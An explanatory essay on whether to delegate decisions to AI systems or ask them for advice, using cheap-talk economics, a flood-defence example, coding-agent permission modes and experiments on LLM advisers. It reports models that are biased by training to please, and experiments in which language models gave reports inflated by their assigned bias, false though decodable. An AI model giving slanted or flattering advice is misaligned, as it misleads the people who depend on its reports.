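# Delegating Decisions to AI Systems or Asking Them for Advice

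## The choice between advice and delegation

A person or organisation facing a decision often has access to a person or system that knows more about the matter. The decision-maker, who holds the right to decide and bears the result, can ask this adviser for advice and then choose, or can delegate, which means giving the adviser the right to choose. Economists have studied this choice between advice and delegation for decades with boards, managers and experts in mind. It now arises whenever somebody gives a question or a task to an AI system.

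If the adviser's aims match the decision-maker's, it hardly matters whether the decision-maker asks for advice or delegates. If their aims differ, the adviser has reason to slant its advice, and it will also skew any decision delegated to it toward its own aims. The decision-maker can avoid both problems by deciding alone, but then loses the benefit of what the adviser knows.

### Selling a house, changing a program

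A homeowner who wants to sell can judge the offers herself, ask an estate agent whether an offer is good, or authorise the agent to accept whichever offer the agent thinks best. The agent knows the local market better than she does. But according to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the selling agent usually keeps only 1.5 percent of the price, out of a total commission of 6 percent, and pays substantial marketing costs. If two more weeks on the market would add $10,000 to the price, the owner would gain $9,400 after commission, while the agent would gain $150, less the cost of the extra marketing. The agent therefore has a reason to describe a middling offer as a good one.

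Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, looked for this effect by comparing houses that agents sold for clients with houses that agents sold for themselves. Their data covered about 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, including roughly 3,300 of agents' own homes. After controlling for observable features, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Agents may own better houses in ways that listings do not record, which could account for part of the price gap. But both differences are in the direction expected from the agents' commission. In the theory that Levitt and Syverson tested, the agent persuades the client to sell too cheaply and too quickly. The right to refuse an offer gives little protection to a client who has no other source of information about what the house is worth.

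Coding agents, AI systems that read and change software on a user's instructions, offer the same three arrangements. A programmer can write the code unaided, or she can use Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code's documentation describes several permission modes. In plan mode, which is a form of advice, the agent reads the files and proposes changes, and normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan. In manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, which is close to delegation, it acts without routine prompts, while a second model screens its actions and blocks those that go beyond the request or look dangerous. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or her organisation has chosen another.

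Most real use mixes advice and delegation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each meaningful decision in the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). The model's attributions are imprecise, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if many of them were wrong. In a typical session, then, the user uses the agent as an adviser when deciding what to build and delegates most decisions about implementation.

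### Formal and real authority

Manual mode is a middle course in which little happens without the user's consent, but its safety depends on whether the user has real authority as well as formal authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) drew this distinction for firms. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what happens. A board has formal authority over the chief executive, but a board that knows little about a proposal will usually do best to approve it, because any alternative it picked might be worse. The chief executive then has real authority without formal authority.

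Their model makes it possible to say what the right to overrule is worth. A principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) each try to learn which of several projects is good. Let *p* be the probability that the principal finds out and *q* the probability that the agent does. The principal's best project earns her *B*; the agent's favourite earns her, on average, a fraction *c* of that, where *c* measures how far their interests coincide. Leaving aside the cost of investigating:

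- If the principal keeps formal authority, she picks her own best project when she is informed and otherwise approves what the agent proposes. She expects *pB* + (1 − *p*)*qcB*.
- If she delegates, the agent picks its favourite when it is informed and otherwise takes her suggestion. She expects *qcB* + (1 − *q*)*pB*.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *pq*(1 − *c*)*B*. For given values of *p* and *q*, formal authority makes a difference only when both parties are informed and they disagree. Suppose a reviewer forms an independent view of one proposed change in twenty, and works with an agent that always knows its options and whose favourite is worth 80 percent of the best one. Her right to overrule is worth 0.05 × 1 × 0.2, or one percent of *B*, so in practice she has delegated even though she formally decides everything.

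Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, published these figures to justify changing the default. The 97 percent approval rate does not prove inattention, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Aghion and Tirole also point out that how often a boss overrules a subordinate is a poor measure of control, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. The difference between the two rates is more informative than either alone, and users seem to judge the plans but approve individual steps with little scrutiny.

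Aghion and Tirole list conditions that push a principal towards this kind of approval, and two of them describe the user of a coding agent fairly well. One is overload, when a principal has authority over too many matters to have time to learn about each. The other is urgency, because time spent checking delays the project's earnings, and a principal with a short horizon will make only a cursory check. Their main argument for delegating is that an employee whom nobody can overrule has more reason to find things out. This applies less easily to a software agent, whose diligence may not depend on the prospect of a veto in the same way.

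Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a study of AI decision support in organisations, observes that a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers retain the sign-off. A manager who chooses carefully among three options still makes no decision about a fourth that the system left out.

Routinely approving an agent's proposals is nearly equivalent to delegating to it, but less so when the agent could do serious damage. In the basic model, approving a proposal without checking it never harms the principal on average. Aghion and Tirole note that the case for keeping formal authority is stronger where the agent could sometimes impose a very bad decision, as a coding agent could by deleting a production database. A veto may be worth keeping even if the user exercises it only once a year. Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate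 arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop or reverse the action afterwards at some loss to herself. She then intervenes only when the damage would exceed that loss. Experienced users of Claude Code appear to drift towards a similar arrangement. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a Digital Watch report on a study by Anthropic, describes users who approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience but interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

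### What it means for an AI system to have a bias

Bias here means the distance between the action that the adviser's behaviour favours and the action that is best for the decision-maker. The estate agent's bias comes from a commission, but an AI system can be biased in this sense without earning a commission or having desires or intentions. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) similarly propose treating an AI consultant as an economic agent, because training leads the system to act *as though* it were maximising some set of preferences, which may differ from the user's.

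One source of the difference is that developers train AI systems using ratings of helpfulness as a proxy for good decisions, because ratings are far easier to measure. In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, the system's payoff therefore depends only on the conversation and the facts, not on what happens after the user acts. A human consultant, by contrast, may care whether the project succeeds, if only because success looks good on a résumé. Suppose a user is choosing between two similar products and the system has information about their features. If training rewards the impression of helpfulness, it may over-reward answers that are convincing or that suggest a new course, and the system will emphasize surprising features even when they are unrepresentative. Immorlica and colleagues construct a numerical case in which every statement the system makes is accurate and a rational user still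 gains nothing from consulting it. A tendency to please has a similar effect, because agreement raises the user's satisfaction at the time of the rating whether or not it improves the decision.

The provider's own choices are another source of bias. Park compared versions of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, before and after the fine-tuning that developers call alignment, and also tested commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The fine-tuned Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances of a business decision gave a legitimate reason to, and its rankings implied different priorities among stakeholders. The commercial models were at least comparably rigid, but the evidence for them is indirect because Park had no versions without the fine-tuning to compare. Park uses "alignment" to mean conformity to the vendor's values. Since bias is relative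 to the decision-maker, a model can be well aligned in that sense and still be biased from a particular company's standpoint. A provider could also tune a system to increase its own revenue, for instance by having it favour the provider's products. That would be the closest parallel to the estate agent, but Park's experiments concern values and do not test for it.

A user who knows of such a slant may try to compensate for it. Immorlica and colleagues consider a designer who builds in a penalty to steer the system away from certain outcomes, and a user who misstates her preferences to cancel the penalty. This can work if she knows which options are available, but otherwise the same misstatement can leave her with an option she would never have picked.

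Bias is also different from error. When a system invents facts, its errors may fall on either side of the truth. In the simplest theory, the adviser knows the facts perfectly but is always biased in the same direction and by the same amount. Real systems are biased and make errors, and their bias may vary, but this simplification is useful because it isolates the effect of a difference in aims.

### A running example: flood defences

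A city must decide how much to spend on flood defences. The correct sum, called the *state*, depends on things the city does not know, such as the condition of the riverbanks and future rainfall. It lies between 0 and 100 million, and the city considers every value equally likely. The *action* is the sum the city spends. The *loss* is the square of the error in millions, so spending 10 million too much or too little gives a loss of 100, and an error of 20 million gives a loss of 400. Underspending would be worse in practice, but treating both errors alike keeps the arithmetic simple. An AI adviser knows the correct sum but has a bias of β million, so if the correct sum is 40 million, it favours spending 40 + β million.

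If the city decides alone, its best choice is the middle of the range, 50 million. Any other sum *x* adds (*x* − 50)² to the average loss. The error is then anything up to 50 million in either direction, and its average square is the variance of a quantity spread evenly over a range of 100:

100² ÷ 12 ≈ 833.

If the city delegates without limits, the adviser spends β million too much every time, and the loss is β² whatever the correct sum is. The loss is 100 when β is 10, 400 when it is 20 and 1,600 when it is 40. Full delegation therefore beats deciding alone as long as β is below about 28.9 (the square root of 833), which is more than a quarter of the whole range. This assumes the adviser can spend more than 100 million when the correct sum is near the top of the range. A hard ceiling at 100 million would reduce the loss slightly, from 100 to about 93 when β is 10.

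The loss from taking advice is harder to work out, because it depends on what each side expects of the other. The advice is *cheap talk*, meaning that it costs nothing to send, the city cannot verify it, and it binds nobody. Suppose β is 10 and the correct sum is 40. If the city believed every figure it received, the adviser would get its preferred outcome by reporting 50. A city that foresees this will subtract 10 million from each report. But if the city subtracts 10, the adviser does best to report 60, and a city that foresees that will subtract 20.

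A cleverer code would not solve the problem. Suppose the city and the adviser agreed on a language from which the city could work out the correct sum exactly. One message would lead the city to spend 50 million. When the correct sum is 40 million, an adviser biased upward by 10 million would send that message instead of the true one, so the city could no longer work out the correct sum from the messages. Full honesty is therefore not an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. There is always an equilibrium in which the city ignores every message and spends 50 million, with the same loss of 833 as when it decides alone.

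Advice can be vague but still believable, falling between full honesty and useless noise. Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such advice can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer. But closer preferences also reduce the drawbacks of delegation, and according to a 2002 result by the economist Wouter Dessein, which Park cites, delegation is efficient only when preferences are close enough.

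## Comparing delegation with advice when the bias is known

In the flood-defence example, the city's loss is 833 if it decides alone and β² if it delegates without limits. Its loss if it asks for advice depends on how much a biased adviser can credibly tell it. Suppose the city knows β exactly, the adviser knows this, and each reasons carefully about what the other will do. Crawford and Sobel worked out what advice can achieve under these conditions, and their result gives a loss that can be compared with the other two.

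### How vague advice becomes believable

Suppose β is 10 and the adviser can send only two messages, "low" and "high". The city might begin by taking "low" to mean a correct sum below 50 million. It would then spend 25 million after "low" and 75 million after "high", because the midpoint of an interval gives the smallest average squared error. But if the correct sum is 45 million, the adviser favours 55 million, which is closer to 75 million than to 25 million, so it reports "high". It also reports "high" for every other correct sum above 40 million.

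A city that foresees this will take "low" to mean below 40 million, and will spend 20 million after "low" and 70 million after "high". The adviser will then start saying "high" at 35 million. The next revision moves the dividing line to 32.5 million, and the revisions keep shrinking until the line settles at 30 million. The city then spends 15 million after "low" and 65 million after "high". If the correct sum is exactly 30 million, the adviser favours 40 million, which is equally far from both amounts. It prefers 15 million when the correct sum is lower than 30 million and 65 million when it is higher, so it has no reason to misreport, and the city has no reason to change what it spends.

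The advice is believable because it is coarse. The adviser can exaggerate only by raising spending by 50 million, and would want an increase that large only if the correct sum were above 30 million.

This is a partition equilibrium: the adviser credibly reveals only which of a few intervals contains the state. Crawford and Sobel showed that under standard assumptions every equilibrium takes this form. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired without changing the theorem.)

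The number of intervals is always finite, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT. For any two sums that the city might spend in response to advice, there is a correct sum at which the adviser is indifferent between them, so the adviser's preferred spending at that point lies between the two. The city's best spending at that point is β lower, and it must also lie between them, because the city chooses the smaller sum only when the correct sum is below that point and the larger only when it is above. The two sums are therefore at least β apart, so only a finite number fit into the range.

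### Intervals that grow by four times the bias

To find the intervals in general, scale the range of possible states to 1, so that the bias becomes *b* = β ÷ 100. Let *r*, *s* and *t* be three neighbouring boundaries. The city spends (*r* + *s*)/2 if it hears that the state is in the lower interval and (*s* + *t*)/2 if it hears that the state is in the upper one. When the state is exactly *s*, the adviser favours *s* + *b* and must be indifferent between the two, which means that *s* + *b* lies halfway between them:

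*s* + *b* = ½ × [(*r* + *s*)/2 + (*s* + *t*)/2].

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

*t* − *s* = (*s* − *r*) + 4*b*.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If there are *N* intervals and the shortest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to *N*ℓ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. In the flood example, two intervals are possible only if β is below 25, three only if it is below about 8.3, and four only if it is below about 4.2.

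The intervals are shortest at the bottom of the range because the adviser wants more spending. The city can believe a report that little is needed in some detail, because such a report goes against the adviser's interest. A report that much is needed carries less information, since the adviser would like the city to believe it whether or not it is true.

The loss follows from the lengths. Within an interval of length ℓ the average squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the total loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals. For lengths that rise in equal steps of 4*b*, this comes to

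1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss if the *N* intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. Multiplying by 10,000 converts the result to the units of the flood example. The table uses the largest possible *N* for each bias.

| Bias β (millions) | Intervals the adviser can credibly report (millions) | Loss from advice | Loss from delegation |
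|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seven, with widths rising from 2.3 to 26.3 | 33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0–13.3, 13.3–46.7, 46.7–100 | 159 | 25 |
| 10 | 0–30, 30–100 | 308 | 100 |
| 20 | 0–10, 10–100 | 608 | 400 |
| 25 | only 0–100 (nothing credible) | 833 | 625 |
| 30 | only 0–100 (nothing credible) | 833 | 900 |

Delegation does better in every row but the last. Its error never exceeds the bias, whereas with advice the city spends the right amount on average but is often far off in a particular case. For example, with a bias of 10 million and a correct sum of 31 million, the city hears "high" and spends 65 million.

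The pattern also holds for values not in the table. Subtracting *b*² from the loss formula leaves 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 4)/3, which is positive whenever *N* is 2 or more. So in this model delegation beats advice whenever advice conveys any information. With exactly two intervals, the second term is zero, so the gap in the flood example is 208 whatever the bias. For biases between 25 and about 28.9, the city has no reason to believe anything the adviser says, but it still does better by delegating than by deciding alone. Above 28.9, the standard deviation of the state, deciding alone is best.

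### Losing information or losing control

Ottaviani (2000) proved this result for the uniform case in *The Economics of Advice*, a study, supported by the UK's Financial Services Authority, of financial advisers paid by commission. He explains that delegation uses everything the adviser knows, though not to the client's best advantage. Under advice, the client takes the best action given what she has heard, but she hears only part of what the adviser knows, and most of her loss comes from the widest intervals.

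The general result, from Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), is that a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than just consult it, as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Ottaviani, citing the paper's 1999 draft, reports that the proof covers symmetric, convex losses (ones that rise ever faster with the size of the error) and a much wider class of distributions than the uniform one, provided the bias is small enough.

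Small biases favour delegation because the two losses shrink at different rates. The loss from delegation is *b*², while the loss from the best advice is close to *b*/3 when *b* is small. Halving the bias therefore cuts the first to a quarter but the second only to about a half. (The loss formula in Ottaviani's preliminary draft has *N* in its first term where it should have *N*², which makes advice look slower to improve than it is but does not change the ranking.)

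Dessein's condition depends on how large the bias is relative to the uncertainty. If everyone knew from an earlier survey that the correct sum lay within a band of 30 million, its standard deviation would be only 8.7 million, and delegating to an adviser with a bias of 10 million would no longer be worthwhile. Information that only the decision-maker has also complicates the comparison.

Delegation has this advantage only if the city cannot override the adviser. If the city could cut the adviser's orders to correct for the bias, the adviser would inflate them as it inflates its reports, and the orders would serve only as advice. The city gains from delegation because it has given up the right to act on what the adviser's choice reveals. Similarly, a programmer who always reworks an agent's changes to suit herself is taking advice, whatever permission mode she has selected.

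A weaker commitment can sometimes do better than full delegation. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) considers a decision-maker who keeps the decision but can rule out some of her own options before she hears the advice. Suppose β is 20 and the city binds itself to spend either 29 or 71 million. The adviser then reports "low" when the correct sum is below 30 million and "high" otherwise. After either report, the city would like to spend less than the sum intended for that report, but it still prefers that sum to the other one. The loss is about 392, compared with 608 for ordinary advice and 400 for delegation. The gain over delegation is small, and the city must be able to keep to 29 million after a "low" report, when it would rather spend 15 million. Delegating the decision with a ceiling on what the adviser can spend would reduce the loss further.

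### Less informative equilibria and longer conversations

The table shows advice at its best, because it assumes the most informative equilibrium. Whenever *N* intervals are possible, so is every smaller number. With a bias of 5, the city and the adviser could end up in an equilibrium with two intervals, where the loss is 233 instead of 159, or in one where the city ignores every message and the loss is 833. The loss from delegation is 25 regardless, so its advantage over advice would be larger in either case.

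There are still reasons to expect the most informative equilibrium. The adviser's expected loss under advice equals the city's loss plus β², so before the adviser learns the state, both prefer the finest partition. Wolitzky also describes an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel from 2008. Suppose β is 10, the correct sum is 0 and the city ignores all advice. The city spends 50 million and the adviser wants 10 million, so the adviser would be better off proving that nothing is needed, which would bring spending to 0. The city should believe an adviser that wants high spending when it reports the lowest possible need, so the uninformative equilibrium fails. With the two intervals from the table, the city spends 15 million when the correct sum is 0. That is nearer to 10 million than 0 is, so the adviser gains nothing by revealing that no spending is needed. In the uniform case, only the most informative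 equilibrium passes this test.

All of these equilibria assume an adviser that works out its best reply to a strategic listener. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models acting as advisers revealed far more than any of these equilibria allow. The loss from advice in the table is therefore a prediction about strategic advisers and may not apply to a particular AI system.

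Even a strategic adviser may reveal everything it knows if some of its listeners are naive. Ottaviani considers an adviser with many clients, some of whom follow its recommendations exactly, though it cannot tell which. A client who follows every recommendation has in effect delegated. With a bias of 10, and half the clients naive, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser always recommends 20 million more than the correct sum. Sophisticated clients subtract the 20 million and make no error, while naive ones overspend by that amount, for a loss of 400. The exaggeration equals the bias divided by the naive clients' share of the population, so naive clients lose more when a larger share of clients are sophisticated. Sophisticated clients benefit from the presence of naive ones because it allows them to learn the correct sum.

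Real consultations also run over several exchanges, whereas the basic model allows a single message. Wolitzky works through a construction by Krishna and Morgan (2004) in which a second round helps. With a bias of 10, the adviser first reports whether the correct sum is above 20 million. If it is, the two sides run a lottery with a 5-in-9 chance of success, and the adviser may report whether the sum is above 40 million only if the lottery succeeds. They can run the lottery through talk alone if they each name a number at the same time and use the last two digits of the total.

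The risk of losing the lottery keeps the adviser honest in the first round. Suppose the correct sum is 20 million, so the adviser favours 30 million, and its loss is the squared distance from 30. If it admits that the sum is no more than 20, the city spends 10 million and the loss is 400. If it claims that the sum is above 20, there is a 5-in-9 chance that the city spends 30 million, with no loss, and a 4-in-9 chance that the city is told only that the sum is above 20 and spends 60 million, with a loss of 900. The expected loss is again 400, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

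All this reduces the city's loss only from 308 to 300. According to Wolitzky, the construction does as well at this level of bias as the best trusted mediator who filters the messages, and no conversation between the two parties can do better than that. Longer conversation therefore cannot reduce the city's loss below 300, while its loss under delegation is still 100.

### Adding a go-between

A mediator matters more when the bias is large. Wolitzky gives the form of the best mediator's rule. With a fixed probability, the mediator recommends spending β million whatever the adviser reports, and otherwise a sum that depends on the interval. In the flood example, this implies a loss of β(100 − β)/3 for biases up to 50. That equals the loss from delegation when β is 25 and is smaller for larger biases. When β is 28, for instance, the loss is 672 with mediated advice and 784 with delegation. Mediated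 advice therefore becomes better than delegation at a bias slightly below 28.9, the point at which the city would otherwise decide alone, and it remains of some use above 28.9.

A mediator with its own aims can have a similar effect. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister keeps the decision but hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official makes the junior's reports less precise to serve his own interests, which makes the junior more willing to report truthfully. For some range of disagreement, delegation then does strictly worse than communication. This result differs from Dessein's because his comparison is with direct advice, where the decision-maker and the adviser talk only to each other. The benefit depends on finding a mediator with a suitable bias, so the minister has to know both officials' biases.

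Dessein's own proposal is to let an intermediary hear the adviser and then make the decision. He identifies cases in which this is the decision-maker's best option. For example, an adviser with a bias of 25 can tell the city nothing credible. If an intermediary favours 15 million more than the correct sum, the adviser's bias relative to the intermediary is only 10, so the adviser can credibly report whether the correct sum is above or below 30 million. The city loses 308 from the vagueness of that report and 225 from the intermediary's bias, a total of 533, compared with 625 from delegating directly to the adviser. For biases below about 16.7, no such intermediary helps, because the loss of information outweighs the gain in control.

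### When the adviser chooses what to learn

So far the adviser has known the state from the start. In practice somebody has to investigate, and the adviser may choose what to look into. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019) models a case where the best action for the decision-maker and the best action for the adviser are both unknown at first. The two have the same average and the same variance σ², and their correlation ρ lies between 0 and 1. Both parties agree on the status quo, and conflict arises only as information comes in. The adviser chooses how precisely to learn each quantity, at no cost. The decision-maker can see how precise each investigation was but not what it found.

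An expert with full authority learns exactly which action suits it and takes it. The decision-maker's average loss is then 2(1 − ρ)σ². If the expert gathered the same information but could only advise, the decision-maker would discount its advice. The expert can avoid this by learning the decision-maker's best action precisely and its own only roughly. If its knowledge of its own best action is imprecise by the right amount, the action it favours given what it knows is also the one the decision-maker would choose on hearing its advice. The advice is then credible, and the decision-maker's average loss is (1 − ρ)σ², half the loss from delegation.

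The expert will limit its investigation in this way only if biased communication would work badly enough that the expert wants to avoid it, and only if the decision-maker can observe what the expert investigates. Deimen and Szalay find that the first condition holds where extreme disagreement is likely, for example in investment decisions when returns have fat tails. For the second, they give the example of an in-house consultant, whose requests for files the firm can easily monitor. If the investigation were hidden, the expert would have no reason to limit it, and communication would perform badly.

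This result does not overturn Dessein's comparison for the problem he studied. Dessein assumes a fixed bias in one direction, such as a commission creates, whereas Deimen and Szalay assume no such bias remains and that conflict depends on what the expert learns. Their argument therefore does not help a city whose adviser always favours a figure 10 million too high. It is more relevant to an AI system that chooses its own searches and logs them. But a log shows which files the system opened, not what it learned from them, and the system would also have to consider whether it will be believed when choosing its searches. Training may or may not produce that behaviour.

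Deimen and Szalay also describe a 2016 result by Argenziano and colleagues, who keep Crawford and Sobel's fixed bias but let the adviser choose how much to learn. In their model, an adviser who must persuade the decision-maker acquires more information than one with the authority to decide, partly because the decision-maker may stop listening to an adviser who has not done enough research. Aghion and Tirole argue instead that authority encourages a subordinate to investigate, but they assume that the boss may also be informed and overrule the subordinate. In the model by Argenziano and colleagues, the decision-maker learns only from the adviser.

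### When knowing the adviser's favourite is not enough

The flood example also has only one unknown number. Anyone who learns which sum the adviser favours can subtract β to find the correct one, so the adviser has to be vague. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) drops the assumption of a single unknown. A patient may know that his doctor prefers somewhat more aggressive treatment than he would choose himself, but learning which treatment the doctor favours does not tell him which other treatment would suit him better.

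In their model, the line connecting actions to outcomes wanders at random around a downward slope (a Brownian motion with drift). The expert sees the whole line. The decision-maker knows only where it starts, how steeply it falls on average and how much it wanders. He wants an outcome of 0, and the expert wants an outcome of *b*. When the expert recommends an action, the decision-maker can infer that its outcome is *b*. He would like to choose an action a little further down the slope, but the actual line may rise there.

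Consider a simple case in which he learns nothing from the recommendation about the actions beyond it. Let the average slope be −*m* and let each unit of distance add a variance of σ². Moving a small distance *d* past the recommended action reduces his expected loss by about 2*bmd*, because the outcome falls towards 0 on average, but adds σ²*d* through uncertainty. He accepts the recommendation if *b* is no larger than σ²/(2*m*), so in this case the bias must be small or the problem complex enough. Aybas and Callander show that a better recommendation strategy can lead him to accept even when the bias is large, because he can infer from the choice of recommendation that the alternatives are unattractive.

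In the equilibrium they identify, the expert recommends its favourite action and the decision-maker accepts it, although he knows that it serves the expert's interests. The outcome is exactly the one the expert would choose with full authority. The decision-maker loses *b*² either way, so Dessein's reason for delegating, that advice loses information which delegation would use, no longer applies. A homeowner or a board therefore gains very little by keeping the final say in such a problem, even when the decision-maker reviews each recommendation carefully and reasons about it without error.

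This equilibrium exists in only some complex problems, depending on how much a recommendation reveals about nearby actions and on the range of actions available. Where a recommendation reveals too much, the adviser must be vague again. Choosing how much to spend on one kind of flood wall is close to Crawford and Sobel's model, while choosing among many designs whose consequences only the adviser can trace is closer to Aybas and Callander's. Much of what people ask AI systems to do, such as restructuring a program, seems to be of the second kind, since a user who knows that a proposed design is slightly too elaborate does not thereby know how to write a simpler one that works.

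## Measuring what AI advisers report

With a bias of 10, the city loses 308 if it takes advice and 100 if it delegates. The 308 assumes that the adviser conceals as much as it does in equilibrium, and a little more candour would reverse the ranking. If the adviser truthfully named the third of the range that contained the correct sum, the city would lose about 93. In general, intervals of equal width *w* produce a loss of *w*²/12, which is less than the loss from delegating, β², whenever *w* is below about 3.5 times the bias β. The case for delegation therefore depends on how much real advisers conceal.

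### People and learning algorithms

Laboratory experiments suggest that human advisers often reveal more than the theory allows. In Cai and Wang (2006), *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, people played the game that Crawford and Sobel analysed. According to a summary by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, they revealed less when the two sides' preferences were further apart, as predicted, but often revealed more than even the most informative equilibrium permits. A literature review in Lorè and Heydari (2026), *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, adds that people overcommunicate even when they interact only once, so concern for reputation cannot be the whole explanation. Listeners do not always use the extra information well. In some experiments that Lorè and Heydari cite, they trusted senders whose incentives they knew to be slanted, and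 in others they discounted messages too heavily.

Software that learns the game by trial and error gives mixed results. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) simulated an adviser and a decision-maker that both used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more. The two programs settled into equilibrium play. The advice became less informative as the bias grew, and at intermediate biases it matched either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one.

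In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) let only the adviser learn. The decision-maker always knows the adviser's current reporting habits and responds optimally. When the adviser is biased, its reporting never settles. In the simulations, it typically used a single message for all states above some threshold and came close to revealing the exact state below it. At each of these lower states, the adviser gained by switching to the message for the state just above. The decision-maker adjusted, which gave the adviser a reason to inflate its reports again. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows.

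The adviser that Calvano and colleagues simulated exceeds the maximum number of intervals, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes as "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed". The limit holds for equilibria, and this adviser never reaches one. The result depends on a decision-maker who keeps up with every change in the adviser's language. A user who learned that language once and never checked it again would soon misread the adviser.

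### Language models that add their bias to the truth

Language models differ from both of these cases because they are already trained on human text and human ratings. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight of them as advisers. In each prompt, they gave the model the true state (a number between 0 and 1), its own bias and its own objective, and asked it for one short message to the decision-maker. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, which correspond to 0, 1, 4, 8 and 12 million in the flood example. The prompt had three main versions: a neutral one, one instructing the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stating that accurate and honest communication was important.

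The researchers registered a plan for 12,000 calls to four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added more prompts and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. This brought the total to 39,569 calls. They left Llama out of the pooled results because 16 percent of its messages broke the required format.

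They used normalised mutual information to measure how much the messages revealed. It is 0 if a message gives no information about the state and 1 if it identifies which of 20 equal bands contains the state. The table converts the losses to the units of the flood example.

| Bias β (millions) | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | Loss from equilibrium advice | Loss from delegation | Approximate loss from the models' advice, once corrected |
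|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 33 | 1 | below 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 132 | 16 | below 1 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 263 | 64 | 11 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 352 | 144 | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the adviser's median loss in the experiment. Subtracting the squared bias from that loss gives the decision-maker's loss, if her errors average to zero.

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as they would in the best equilibrium. They revealed slightly less as the bias grew. They usually stated a precise figure equal to the state plus their bias, whereas the theory predicts that they would name a broad interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A third of the prompts had asked for honesty, so that instruction cannot have removed the exaggeration.

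The reports are therefore informative but not honest. If an adviser knows the correct sum is 40 million but reports 52 million, its report is false, even though a listener who knows the adviser's bias can work out the correct sum. Inflating the figure this way would be the adviser's best strategy if every listener took its reports at face value.

Revealing everything is also a good strategy against the listener in the experiment, a statistical procedure that learned from the data which states went with which messages. When the bias is 12, an adviser that reveals everything has a loss of 144, because the listener always chooses the correct sum. If the adviser reported only the two equilibrium intervals, its loss would rise to 496, because the listener's choices would also be less accurate. The models had nothing to gain from vagueness, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the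 experiment does not show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when given a hint. In a further test, the prompt included the hint that equilibrium takes the form of intervals, along with the correct number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent, and the four models without reasoning almost never did. The hint made the messages less informative in 30 of 32 combinations of model and bias and increased the adviser's own loss in 29.

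These models may have calculated the intervals or recalled a standard formula from their training data. To check whether they were just following the hint, the researchers also gave them an impossibly large number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, while every other model did so in at most 2 percent. So at least one model seems able to find the strategic answer even when the prompt suggests a different one. A lack of skill does not explain such a model's candour in the main experiment, and the model might not stay candid in a setting that rewarded vagueness.

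### An error in reading the messages

The researchers' first analysis of the hinted messages was badly wrong. Their software took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. This works when every message is just a number. But some hinted messages said "Interval 7" and others gave a range such as 0.51 to 0.74, so the software treated 7 and 0.51 as points on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the correct intervals to six decimal places in 80 percent of its messages, but the software counted only two intervals and calculated an information score of 0.17.

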